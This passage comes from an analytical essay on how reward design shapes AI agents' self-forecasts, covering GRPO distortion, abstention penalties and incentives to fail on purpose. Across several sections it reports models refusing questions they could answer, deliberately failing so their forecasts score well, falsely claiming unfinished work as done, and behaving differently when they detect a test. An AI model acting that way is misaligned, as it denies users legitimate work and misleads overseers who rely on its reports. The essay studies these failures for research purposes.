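Training correctly favours a report of 60% most without the division, but favours 70% and 80% with it. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.146 after a failure and 0.079 after a success, so the division in effect weights successes 1.85 times as heavily as failures. By the earlier formula for outcome weighting, the best report is then about 73%.

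The weighting rises with the forecasts. When the forecasts lie close together around some level *m*, the rewards vary *m*/(1 − *m*) times as much after a failure as after a success. Every smooth proper rule has to keep this balance, and the division removes it. Forecasts above the group's average then gain as much from a success as they lose from a failure. Higher forecasts therefore earn more on average whenever the chance of success is better than even, and training raises the forecasts until they reach the top of the scale. When the chance is worse than even, lower forecasts earn more, and training pushes the forecasts to the bottom.

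Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation. They used GRPO to train a very simple model to forecast events in 20 categories, each with its own fixed probability, and used the log score as the reward. The model ended up predicting 99% for every category with a probability above one-half and 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division.

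They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing the activity of a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with division by the standard deviation and 0.036 without it. Discrimination was also slightly worse with the division (an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.72), presumably because forecasts at the extremes no longer separate a likely effect from a nearly certain one. The model picked the likelier outcome about equally often either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

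In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. In a large group, the division makes training push the model toward distorted probabilities. Each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards that follow that outcome (plus a small constant), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The distortion disappears only if the rewards have the same standard deviation after every outcome.

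They tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, which searched an archive of news articles and forecast events such as policy decisions. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), the untrained model scored 0.731. After training on the log score, it scored 0.687 without the division but 0.779 with it, which is worse than before training. Training on the Brier score instead gave 0.673 without the division and 0.763 with it. About half of this last gap came from 121 invalid answers out of 3,188, which counted as the worst possible forecasts. Without them, the scores would be about 0.67 and 0.71. The division made no significant difference to how often the model's top prediction came true.

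Bereket and Leskovec call the result overconfidence, but the agent's average forecast can still be below its success rate. In the first section's example of 100 bugs, the agent has an 80% chance of success on the easier half and 40% on the harder half. If the division pushed its forecasts to the extremes, the agent would report 100% and 0%. Its average forecast would be 50% and its success rate 60%, so it would be underconfident by ten points on average, with a calibration error of 0.30. The division is also a poor explanation for the optimism of current coding agents. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested failed at most of their tasks, yet their forecasts were far too high. If this distortion had dominated, it would have pushed most of those forecasts towards zero.

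Ye and colleagues point out that the distortion doesn't always make forecasts more extreme. Suppose the true chance is 60% but the model's forecasts cluster around 20%. The rewards then vary four times as much after a success as after a failure, so the division gives failures four times as much weight as successes. For the moment, training pushes forecasts toward 27%.

Neither experiment involved models forecasting their own success, where the effect could differ. All forecasts of a news event share one outcome, but an agent that tries to fix a bug eight times can succeed on some attempts and fail on others. If the developer scores each forecast against its own attempt, successes and failures share one group and therefore one divisor, so in a large group the division should hardly favour either. In a small group some distortion would remain, especially when all the attempts succeed or all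 fail. The full effect would return if the developer scored a whole group of forecasts against a single recorded attempt. Removing the division avoids the problem in every case, and it did not reduce accuracy in these experiments.

### Penalties for false reports of success

Some training discourages overclaiming. Developers can penalize agents for reporting unfinished work as done, and AI companies now publish some results on this behaviour in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model was much less likely than any of its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported.

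Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, puts Fable 5's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If these second-hand figures are right, the improvement didn't extend to every kind of report, because Fable 5 still made false claims in most of its incomplete file reviews in OverclaimBench. Newer models also aren't always more honest in every respect. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, described in a September 2026 card, was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to. However, that is a failure to resist an instruction rather than a misjudgment of its own success.

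Training that penalizes false claims of success but not needless doubt can teach an agent to express doubt needlessly. Suppose hidden tests determine the agent's main reward, and it loses another 4 points if it reports success and the tests fail. Writing "I'm not sure this works" never loses points, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by writing that even when it is 99% sure the tests will pass. An evaluation that counts only false claims, as OverclaimBench does, would give this agent a perfect score.

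Anthropic's documents contain a few signs of excess caution, but most concern refusals. In some cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused acceptable ones more often. Sonnet 5's card reports less hallucination and flattery, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, a label that suggests needless discouragement. In Opus 4.8, excessive refusals fell substantially while reporting of flawed code improved, which shows that honesty about failures needn't bring general caution.

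Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, which covers the company's newest public model, includes advice on turns that end before the work is done and on "caution that builds up". An agent that stops early may be underestimating its chances of success, but it may also be waiting for permission or have misunderstood how much work the user wanted.

Honesty tests may also make models look better than they are, because models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's auditors looked at the model's internal activity during behavioural tests and judged that in 43% of transcripts it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. By cheema's account, the card gives little or no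 estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so the rate of false reports outside tests could be higher or lower than the tests suggest. OpenAI also cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and includes a section on cases in which the model reasons about how a grader will judge it.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the penalty

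None of these results gives the size of a penalty. Kalai and colleagues point out that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but attaches no numbers. That ranking is compatible with a penalty of almost any size. If a correct answer earns 1 point and no answer earns nothing, guessing is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 1% if a wrong answer loses 0.01 points, but only above 99% if it loses 99.

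Even the published test results can be hard to interpret. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and leaves out the number of test items.

As with overconfident forecasts, a model's behaviour alone can't show how heavily training penalised false claims. A new model may make fewer of them because its developer raised the penalty or trained it on more examples of honest reports, or because it keeps better track of what it has done.

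How often graders catch false claims matters as much as the penalty. Suppose an agent knows that its patch failed. Claiming success earns 1 point if the grader believes it and loses 4 if the grader catches it, while admitting the failure earns nothing. If the grader catches a share *d* of false claims, a false claim earns (1 − *d*) − 4*d* on average, or 1 − 5*d*. Lying therefore scores better than admitting failure whenever the grader catches fewer than one false claim in five. One developer could reward honest reports while another, with the same 4-point penalty but less careful graders, rewarded false ones. To work out which way training pushed a model's reports, an outside researcher would need to know how often graders caught false claims, the penalty for a caught claim, and the reward for an accepted one.

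## What happened when the penalty for wrong answers was raised?

When researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers in training, models abstained much more often, mostly on questions they were likely to get wrong. With a large enough penalty, some models stopped answering almost entirely, even when they could have answered correctly. Stating the penalty in a prompt had much less effect. These experiments tested whether models answer questions, so they are only indirect evidence about how models predict their own success on long tasks.

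### Logic puzzles with six penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li's *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a training method called Reinforced Hesitation, in which a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, gets 0 for "I don't know" and loses λ points for a wrong answer. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, one for each penalty: λ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The models had to work out which of five to seven islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy, and the rest had more complicated statements.

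Under the threshold rule derived earlier, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The figures below come from more than one evaluation and are not entirely consistent with each other.

| λ | Threshold | Abstained, easy | Abstained, hard | Wrong answers | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | near 0% | near 0% | about 15% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | about 10% | about 60% | under 2% | 95% |
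| 2 | 67% | 5–10% | 60–95% | under 2% | 97% |
| 5 | 83% | 5–10% | 60–95% | under 2% | – |
| 10 | 91% | about 10% | over 95% | under 1% | over 99% |
| 20 | 95% | all | all | none | – |

The λ = 1 copy was far more accurate than the rule requires. A model that answered whenever it had a better than even chance of being right would normally make many mistakes. One likely reason is that a model can check its solution to a puzzle. It is nearly certain once it finds an assignment that fits every statement, and before that it has little evidence for any answer, so few puzzles fall close to any threshold.

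Some of the abstentions were overcautious. The λ = 1 copy abstained in 53% of its attempts at one puzzle that the λ = 0 copy solved 84% of the time. The λ = 10 copy abstained in 72% of its attempts at another puzzle that the λ = 0 copy always solved. Mohamadi and colleagues chose these puzzles because they were striking, so these two cases don't indicate how common overcaution was.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics and with Qwen3-1.7B on multiple-choice medical questions.

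| λ | Threshold | Mathematics: abstained | Mathematics: accuracy when answering | Medicine: abstained | Medicine: accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 93% | 46% | 59% |
| 2 | 67% | 8% | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| 10 | 91% | 34% | 96% | over 99% | – |

Accuracy stayed much closer to the threshold on the medical questions, which a model can't easily check by reasoning. Abstaining on nearly all of them at λ = 10 was also close to the best available policy, because no copy had reached 91% accuracy even on the few medical questions it answered.

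Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models abstained on the right mathematics problems by measuring how many of those problems the λ = 0 copy solved. That copy solved 88% of all problems, but only 34% of those the λ = 1 copy usually declined. The λ = 10 copy usually declined about a third of the problems, and the λ = 0 copy solved 75% of those. That is below the 91% threshold, so declining them as a group was better than answering them, but it lost many correct answers.

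### Why the largest penalty silenced the model

The threshold rule doesn't explain why the λ = 20 copy abstained on every puzzle. Under the λ = 20 scoring, the copy trained at λ = 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains scores zero. The same small model could therefore have learned a much better policy than the one training at λ = 20 produced.

The penalty for bad formatting may be part of the cause. Mohamadi and colleagues wanted to keep it in a fixed ratio to the penalty for errors, so the two rose together. A response lost λ/2 points if it ran past 4,096 tokens (word fragments) or broke the required format. At the start of training, about a quarter of responses to easy puzzles and nine tenths of responses to hard ones ran over the limit. Suppose a model runs over the limit on a quarter of the easy puzzles and solves the rest. It gains an average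 of 0.75 points per puzzle from those it solves and loses 0.25 × λ/2 from the others, for a total of +0.125 at λ = 5, −0.5 at λ = 10 and −1.75 at λ = 20. With either of the two largest penalties, even this model would score higher by giving up early.

The models' explanations give this some support. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, the model cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". At λ = 10, however, models more often cited the difficulty of the puzzle. Abstention also became common only as formatting errors approached zero. The models may have learned that giving up kept them within the limit, or they may have learned the format first and then reacted to the penalty for errors. Training at λ = 20 with a small, fixed formatting penalty would help settle this, but the researchers didn't report such a run.

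Another cause is that a model that has stopped answering can't learn that answering would earn more reward. Suppose it answers once in 1,000 attempts and training compares eight attempts at each puzzle. In more than 99% of groups, all eight attempts are abstentions with the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The λ = 10 copy came close to this state, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but its abstention rate fell to about 10% by step 300. Training ended at step 312, so the λ = 20 copy might have recovered with more training.

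Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, produced this kind of collapse deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of factual questions it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong, with a penalty for errors. On 500 of the easier questions, the median probability that it would answer fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% of them right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the harder questions, and the model kept answering the easier ones. Penalties on the harder questions had evidently taught it to refuse questions in general.

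A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed within ten steps. It gave almost no answers for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered. During such a collapse, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which can be mistaken for progress. Many developers also penalize a model for drifting from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that this safeguard fails under certain conditions, because its effect weakens at the same rate as the learning signal.

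They argue that a model collapses only if answering everything would lose it points on average. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 0 copy's final accuracy was 84%, just above the threshold for λ = 5 and below the thresholds for λ = 10 and λ = 20. Abstention on easy puzzles surged only at those two higher settings. But on the medical questions, answering everything would have lost points at λ = 2 and λ = 5, and those copies still answered some questions, so this condition isn't enough by itself to cause collapse.

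Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ran a simpler test in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained another small model on school mathematics problems, which it got right 70% of the time when it answered. From that average, they predicted that the model would stop answering if λ was above 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. It kept answering at a λ of about 2.9, but in both runs at about 9.4 it ended up answering at most 3% of problems. At a λ of 9.4, the model should still answer any problem it has more than a 90% chance of getting right, and a model with 70% accuracy on school mathematics surely has many of those. The penalty had acted on the model's average chance of success rather than on its chance for each problem.

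The version of GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation causes a different error. If the model answers in one attempt out of a group of eight and abstains in the other seven, the division gives a right answer +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whatever the penalty λ is. Che and colleagues show that once answers are rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering moves to 50%. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version without the division, so this didn't affect their results.

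### Telling a model about the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also stated the scoring rules in prompts to 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and asked the models to maximize their expected score. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But no model abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, and error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. Abstention was also rare on school mathematics. In one case, DeepSeek-V3's response concluded that "I don't know" was the safest reply to an ambiguous problem but still gave a wrong answer.

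Graduate-level science questions were an exception for some models. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of them with no stated penalty and on 21% when an error would lose 100 points. DeepSeek-Chat went from 2% to 11%.

The researchers repeated the test on the small model they used for medicine, before training it with any penalty for errors. It abstained on 6.6% of questions when the stated penalty was 1 and 5.9% when it was 5. Separate copies trained at those penalties abstained on 46% and 93% of questions. Training one model with a different stated penalty on each mathematics problem had only a weak effect.

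Later studies show that how often models abstain depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open-weight models, telling them to abstain unless their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o rarely made Gemma 3 27B abstain, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the strictest threshold.

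Some newer models do respond to a stated threshold, so Mohamadi and colleagues' description, "penalty-blind", is too strong for them. Moon notes that the four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. But according to Moon, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that abstention stayed nearly flat as the stated penalty changed. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may follow such instructions better.

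### A penalty on a different kind of confidence

*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an asymmetric penalty, but it defines confidence as how much more likely the model is to produce a particular answer than it was before training, not as a probability the model states. A wrong answer whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.7% counts as overconfident, even though the model still almost never gives it.

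The method multiplies the usual penalty for a wrong answer by 1 + α ln(1 + e^*c*), where *c* is the logarithm of that change in probability and α sets the strength of the increase. With α = 1, the multiplier is 1.69 for a wrong answer whose probability hasn't changed, 3.13 for one that has become 7.4 times as likely, and 1.05 for one that has become one-twentieth as likely. Rewards for correct answers stay the same.

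Xu and colleagues applied this to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a mathematics problem at least once in a given number of attempts, especially when that number was large. This is evidence that penalizing some errors more heavily can stop a model from settling on a few wrong approaches. The researchers didn't measure stated forecasts, so the result doesn't show whether those rise or fall.

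Even the claim about targeting is uncertain, because in practice the method divides *c* by the number of tokens in the answer. If a 500-token answer has become 7.4 times as likely, *c* shrinks from 2 to 0.004 and the multiplier is about 1.70, almost the same as for an unchanged answer. On long answers, the method may therefore work mainly by penalizing all errors more.

### From abstentions to forecasts

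Reinforced Hesitation shows that an unequal penalty can greatly change when a model chooses to answer, and that the change can be larger than the best score requires. But an abstention, like a yes or no, reveals little about the probability behind it. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a mathematics model to state its confidence, using a reward based on the Brier score, and had it answer only when its confidence was at least 91%. It abstained on 55% of problems, compared with 34% for the λ = 10 copy, with almost the same share of wrong answers. In theory, the two methods should give the same result, so even a model's abstention rate is a poor guide to the confidence it would state.

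The puzzle models decided whether to answer after working on the puzzle, and when they abstained, it was often because they had got stuck. When a developer asks a coding agent for a forecast before it starts, the agent has no such evidence. Its forecasts could therefore still be far too high even if it abstained at the right times.

A model trained to state probabilities probably wouldn't stop answering in the same way. If it forecasts every task and then attempts it, it always has an outcome to learn from, however low its forecast. It could still learn to report the same low number for everything, but a proper scoring rule would then reward it for raising the forecasts that were too low.

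Bottman and Oblomkov's other experiments bear more directly on overclaiming and underclaiming. They trained two small coding models to judge whether short programs were correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed reward, since tests can miss bugs, while "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. When trying to prove a bug earned slightly less on average than the fixed reward, both models learned to call buggy programs correct. When it earned three times as much, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. The direction of the false claims thus depended on which verdict earned more, though there were only one or two runs at each setting and the models hadn't written the programs they judged.

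In a related logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether such models still had the right information. They fitted a probe to the original model's internal activations and applied it, unchanged, to ten models that had learned to give the false verdict. The probe still separated true from false cases well (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99). The training had changed the models' reports far more than the information behind them, which is the pattern we would expect in a biased self-forecast.

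No published study seems to have directly varied the penalties for overclaiming and underclaiming when agents forecast their own success. Tan and colleagues came closest, but their models stated confidence in answers they had already worked out, and reporting the true probability was still the best strategy under their reward schemes. The evidence on agents' claims to have completed a task is also indirect. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI attributed its older model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, but an explanation after the fact is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

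The missing experiment would train three copies of a coding agent on the same long tasks, with the same reward for finishing them, and have each copy forecast its success before starting. The forecast penalty would count failures four times as heavily as successes for the first copy, count both equally for the second, and count successes four times as heavily as failures for the third. On tasks with a 60% chance of success, the earlier formula gives best forecasts of 27%, 60% and 86%, respectively. The researchers would have to repeat each run several times, since Bottman and Oblomkov found that two runs with identical settings can end with opposite results.

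The time required may be one reason nobody has done this. Each puzzle model learned from about 640,000 attempts, and a single attempt at a long coding task can take hours. Researchers could avoid most of that time by training the forecasts on recorded outcomes, as long as the agent's success rate stayed the same. A quicker first step would be to ask the existing puzzle models for their chance of success before each puzzle. Suppose the λ = 10 copy gave lower forecasts than the λ = 1 copy on puzzles that both could solve equally well when made to answer. That would mean the penalty on wrong answers had biased the forecasts, even though the forecasts themselves were never scored.

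## When does a model gain by failing as it predicted?

The case for proper scoring rules assumes that forecasters can't affect the outcomes they predict, as a weather forecaster can't affect the rain. An agent that predicts its own success also does the work, so it can affect the outcome, but mostly by making failure more likely. An agent with a 40% chance of fixing a bug can't raise that chance to 100% at will, but it can lower it to zero by submitting an empty patch.

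Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 1 point for fixing a bug and, whether or not it succeeds, subtracts twice the Brier score of its forecast. If the agent has a 40% chance of success, tries its best and reports 40%, its average Brier score is 0.24, so its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. If it reports 0% and fails on purpose, its forecast is perfect and its reward is 0, which is higher than the expected reward for trying and forecasting honestly.

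Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of success if it tries, and forecasts that chance honestly. With a weight of 2 on the Brier score, its expected reward for trying is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so the agent does better by predicting failure and failing on purpose, which gives a reward of 0. With a weight of 1, the combination that Damani and colleagues proposed, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so trying is better whenever success is possible. If the developer scores only the forecast, the expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), and even an agent with a 99% chance of success does slightly better by failing as it predicted.

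"On purpose" needn't mean that the agent has a plan, since training can reinforce giving up like any other habit that earns more reward.

### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues observed this when they trained models under rewards that favour deliberate failure. When they scored Qwen 2.5 (3B) only on its stated confidence, using either the Brier score or the log score, its accuracy never rose above 0.03% on any of the four datasets. Its calibration was nearly perfect. The remaining error of about 0.005 arose because the format treated a stated confidence of 0 as about 0.5%.

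The doubled Brier penalty had a more selective effect on modified HotpotQA, the question set with two sources missing. The missing sources were irrelevant to easy questions, while medium questions required one of them and hard questions required both.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | Brier score, all questions | AUROC, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | 63% | 43% | 21% | 0.55 | 0.53 |
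| The same, minus the Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| The same, minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus the log score | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.97 |

Compared with the first row, the doubled penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The log score reduced them further, as the theory predicts, because under that reward an honest attempt loses points on average when its chance of being right is below about 65%. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

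The last two columns improve as accuracy falls. When a model doesn't attempt a question, its failure is easy to forecast, and the question is easy to tell apart from those it does attempt. A developer who compared these models only by their forecasts would choose the one that answered the fewest questions correctly.

The model could answer about a fifth of the hard questions from memory even when their sources were missing, but under the doubled penalty it lost half of those answers by declining. Declining is not necessarily better for users, who could decide for themselves whether to check an answer marked "20% likely".

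On the other three datasets, the doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on BigMath (67%) and ordinary HotpotQA (65%), but accuracy fell to 0.02% on DeepMath-103K, where a reward for right answers alone produced 42%. The difference seems to depend on whether the model can learn to answer more than half of the questions, the point above which an honest attempt earns more reward than failing as predicted. Qwen 3 (4B) fits the same pattern. Under the doubled penalty, it got 69% right on DeepMath-103K but lost accuracy on modified HotpotQA, mostly on the medium and hard questions.

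But a model doesn't always learn to fail when it has an incentive to. On the hardest third of BigMath, Qwen 2.5 answered only 32% of questions correctly, so it would have earned more by giving up on many of them. It kept trying, and its accuracy was almost the same as under the ordinary reward. Perhaps its average success on BigMath was high enough that it seldom tried giving up. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, too, the model's average accuracy seemed to determine whether it stopped answering. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model learns to give up.

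### What a safe reward requires

In Tan and colleagues' setup, a model that states confidence *c* earns *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. They ask that these rewards meet three conditions. First, higher confidence should never earn less when the answer is right, or more when it is wrong. Second, reporting the true probability of being right should earn the highest expected reward. Third, an honest model's expected reward should never fall as its chance of being right rises, so that it never gains by lowering that chance.

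They prove that a smooth reward meets all three requirements exactly when there is a function *h*(*c*) such that

*f*′(*c*) / (*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*) / *c* = *h*(*c*), with *h*(*c*) ≤ 0 for every *c*, and *f*(0) ≥ *g*(0),

where *f*′ and *g*′ are the slopes of the two functions, and *f*(0) and *g*(0) are the values they approach as confidence nears zero. The conditions on *h* restate the balance that every proper rule must keep. Only the last condition is about deliberate failure. It requires that a model that has reported almost no chance of success should earn at least as much by succeeding as by failing.

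Checking the lowest confidence is enough because the gap between *f* and *g* can only widen as confidence rises. The doubled Brier penalty fails the check, since a success after a forecast of 0% earns 1 − 2 = −1, while a failure earns 0. With a weight of 1, both earn 0, so the reward barely passes. The log score fails at any weight because its penalty for an unexpected success has no limit. A developer can fix this by using a small weight and barring forecasts too close to 0%. Tan and colleagues tried this with a weight of about 0.19, and accuracy stayed close to accuracy under the ordinary reward.

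The incentive to fail therefore comes from the penalty for underclaiming. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for success and multiplies the Brier score by 4 when the agent fails and by 1 when it succeeds. This biases the forecast downward, but an agent with a 40% chance of success still expects +0.06 points if it tries and gives its best-scoring report. If the developer swaps the two factors, the same agent expects −0.04 points, and it would score higher by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below 43%. The incentive depends on the size of the underclaiming penalty rather than its ratio to the overclaiming penalty. Factors of 1 for success and 0.25 for failure have the same 4-to-1 ratio as the swapped factors, but they leave trying worthwhile whatever the agent's chance of success.

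A reward can pass the test and still give an agent little incentive to try harder on difficult tasks. Suppose extra work would raise an agent's chance of success from 10% to 30%. Its expected reward would rise by 0.20 points under right-or-wrong grading, by 0.08 if the developer also subtracts the Brier score, and by only 0.045 under the Brier-log hybrid. This might help explain why Qwen 2.5 ended up much less accurate on DeepMath-103K with the hybrid than with the Brier-based reward, although Tan and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

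### Becoming predictable by getting worse

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) reports a similar result from a different method. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make their failures easier to forecast, but the forecasts came from a statistical formula rather than from the models. A developer rates how badly a model does on each task in a small test, and the formula extends the trend in the ten worst ratings to estimate the worst failure among many more tasks in real use. The estimate can be far too low if real use includes a rare kind of failure that the test missed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models directly to shrink the gap between the estimate and the actual worst failure.

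The plain version of this training often made models predictable by making them worse at many tasks. In one illustrative run, a language model had to keep a password secret. For one password, the formula estimated a 35% chance of a leak on the most dangerous prompt, when the true chance was 93%. After training, the estimate matched the true chance, which had risen to 98%.

To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum discarded any part of a training update that would have raised the risk on a task, so the forecast error could only push the model's behaviour towards safety. In the password game, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the chance of a leak on the worst prompt fell by a factor of about 10^40, and the squared error of the forecast shrank about 60-fold. Ordinary safety training reduced leaks just as much but improved the forecast less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour in normal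 conversations far more. In a simple maze with traps, the new training cut the worst-case loss to less than a third and also improved average performance.

Developers can't easily copy this method for a coding agent, because it requires knowing how each small change to the model alters the risk on each task. The researchers could calculate this exactly in both experiments, but an agent that works for hours and then passes or fails hidden tests provides no such measure. The models were also small, and the researchers built the rare failures into the tasks.

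### Keeping a promise made before the work

An agent that forecasts its success before a long task may later have an incentive to fail, because the forecast is already fixed. Suppose the doubled Brier penalty applies and the agent has forecast a 20% chance of success. Failing then scores −0.08 and succeeding scores −0.28, so an agent that finds the fix halfway through would score higher by discarding it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents learn to do this. The analysis comes from economists and computer scientists who studied human workers.

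*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) considers a worker, such as a software engineer, who helps predict how long a task will take and then does it. If the company penalizes the squared error of the prediction, a worker who predicts five hours and finishes in three can avoid the penalty by pretending to work for another two. A manager and worker can also collude, with the manager predicting a long time and the worker slowing down to match it.

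Their solution keeps the squared-error penalty but adds a term that depends only on the actual time, and so doesn't affect the best prediction. For tasks that take at most ten hours, one such score is

−20*x* + 2*xm* − *m*²,

where *x* is the actual time and *m* the predicted one. After a prediction of five hours, finishing in three earns −55 and waiting until five earns −75. The best prediction is still the average time the worker expects to need. The analysis assumes that workers can't report a task as complete before it is. AI agents can, as the false claims in OverclaimBench show, so the same score might lead an agent to stop early and say it had finished unless someone checked the work.

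Soviet planners faced the same problem with factory output. A manager's bonus depended on meeting a target, so managers understated what their factories could produce and got easy targets. A reform that began in 1971 let each factory choose its target and paid it more for choosing a high one. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), worked out what the new bonus rewarded.

The planners first propose a tentative target *T* with a bonus *B*. The manager then picks a target *F*, which changes the planned bonus to *B* + β(*F* − *T*). Once the factory has produced an amount *y*, it receives

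- *B* + β(*F* − *T*) + α(*y* − *F*) if it met or exceeded its target, or
- *B* + β(*F* − *T*) − γ(*F* − *y*) if it fell short,

where the three rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. Applied to a coding agent, *F* could be the number of bugs in a batch that it says it will fix. The table shows its bonus if the tentative target is 50 bugs for 100 points, and the rates are α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 6.

| Forecast | Fixes 50 | Fixes 60 | Fixes 70 |
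|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| 60 | 60 | 120 | 130 |
| 70 | 20 | 80 | 140 |

Each column is highest where the forecast matches the result, so an agent that knows how many bugs it can fix should forecast that number. Each row rises from left to right, so the agent gains by fixing more bugs whatever it forecast. It gains α for each bug it fixes beyond its forecast, but would have gained the larger amount β if it had forecast that bug, so it doesn't benefit from hiding capacity.

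When the result is uncertain, Weitzman shows that the best forecast is the one the agent will meet or exceed with probability

(γ − β) / (γ − α).

Here that is 4/5, so the agent should forecast the 20th percentile of its likely results. The 4:1 linear penalty gave the same answer earlier, because the bonus combines that penalty with a reward for output. The bonus equals a fixed amount plus β for every bug fixed, minus γ − β = 4 for each bug overclaimed and β − α = 1 for each bug underclaimed. Exceeding the forecast raises the bonus because the penalty for underclaiming is smaller than the reward for the extra output. Tan and colleagues' last condition places the same requirement on a forecast of 0%. Soviet instructions set γ at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it. If both differ by exactly 30%, the best forecast is the median.

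Suppose each extra bug takes effort that the agent counts as a loss of 3 points. It will do the extra work to avoid falling short, which would lose it 6 points, but not to exceed its forecast, which would earn only 1. Whenever the batch turns out harder than expected, the agent's result will match its forecast exactly. By Weitzman's analysis, the 3-point loss then replaces γ in the formula, and the best forecast rises to the median of what the agent would achieve without the extra work. An observer who saw so many results match the forecasts might conclude that the agent knows its abilities very well.

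Another weakness appears over several years, because planners tended to set new targets from recent results, a habit known as the ratchet principle. A factory that did unusually well could expect a harder target next time, so it had reason to hold back, even under a bonus that rewarded extra output that year. Weitzman admits that the reform didn't remove this problem, though it helped by fixing the terms for five years at a time. Training would give an agent the same reason to hold back if its reward covered a series of tasks and good results made the later ones harder. If the developer scores every task separately, holding back on one doesn't increase the agent's reward on the next.

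Weitzman analyzed what the bonus rewards, but he had little evidence of how managers responded. Some factories reportedly had trouble understanding the scheme.

### When the forecast itself changes the result

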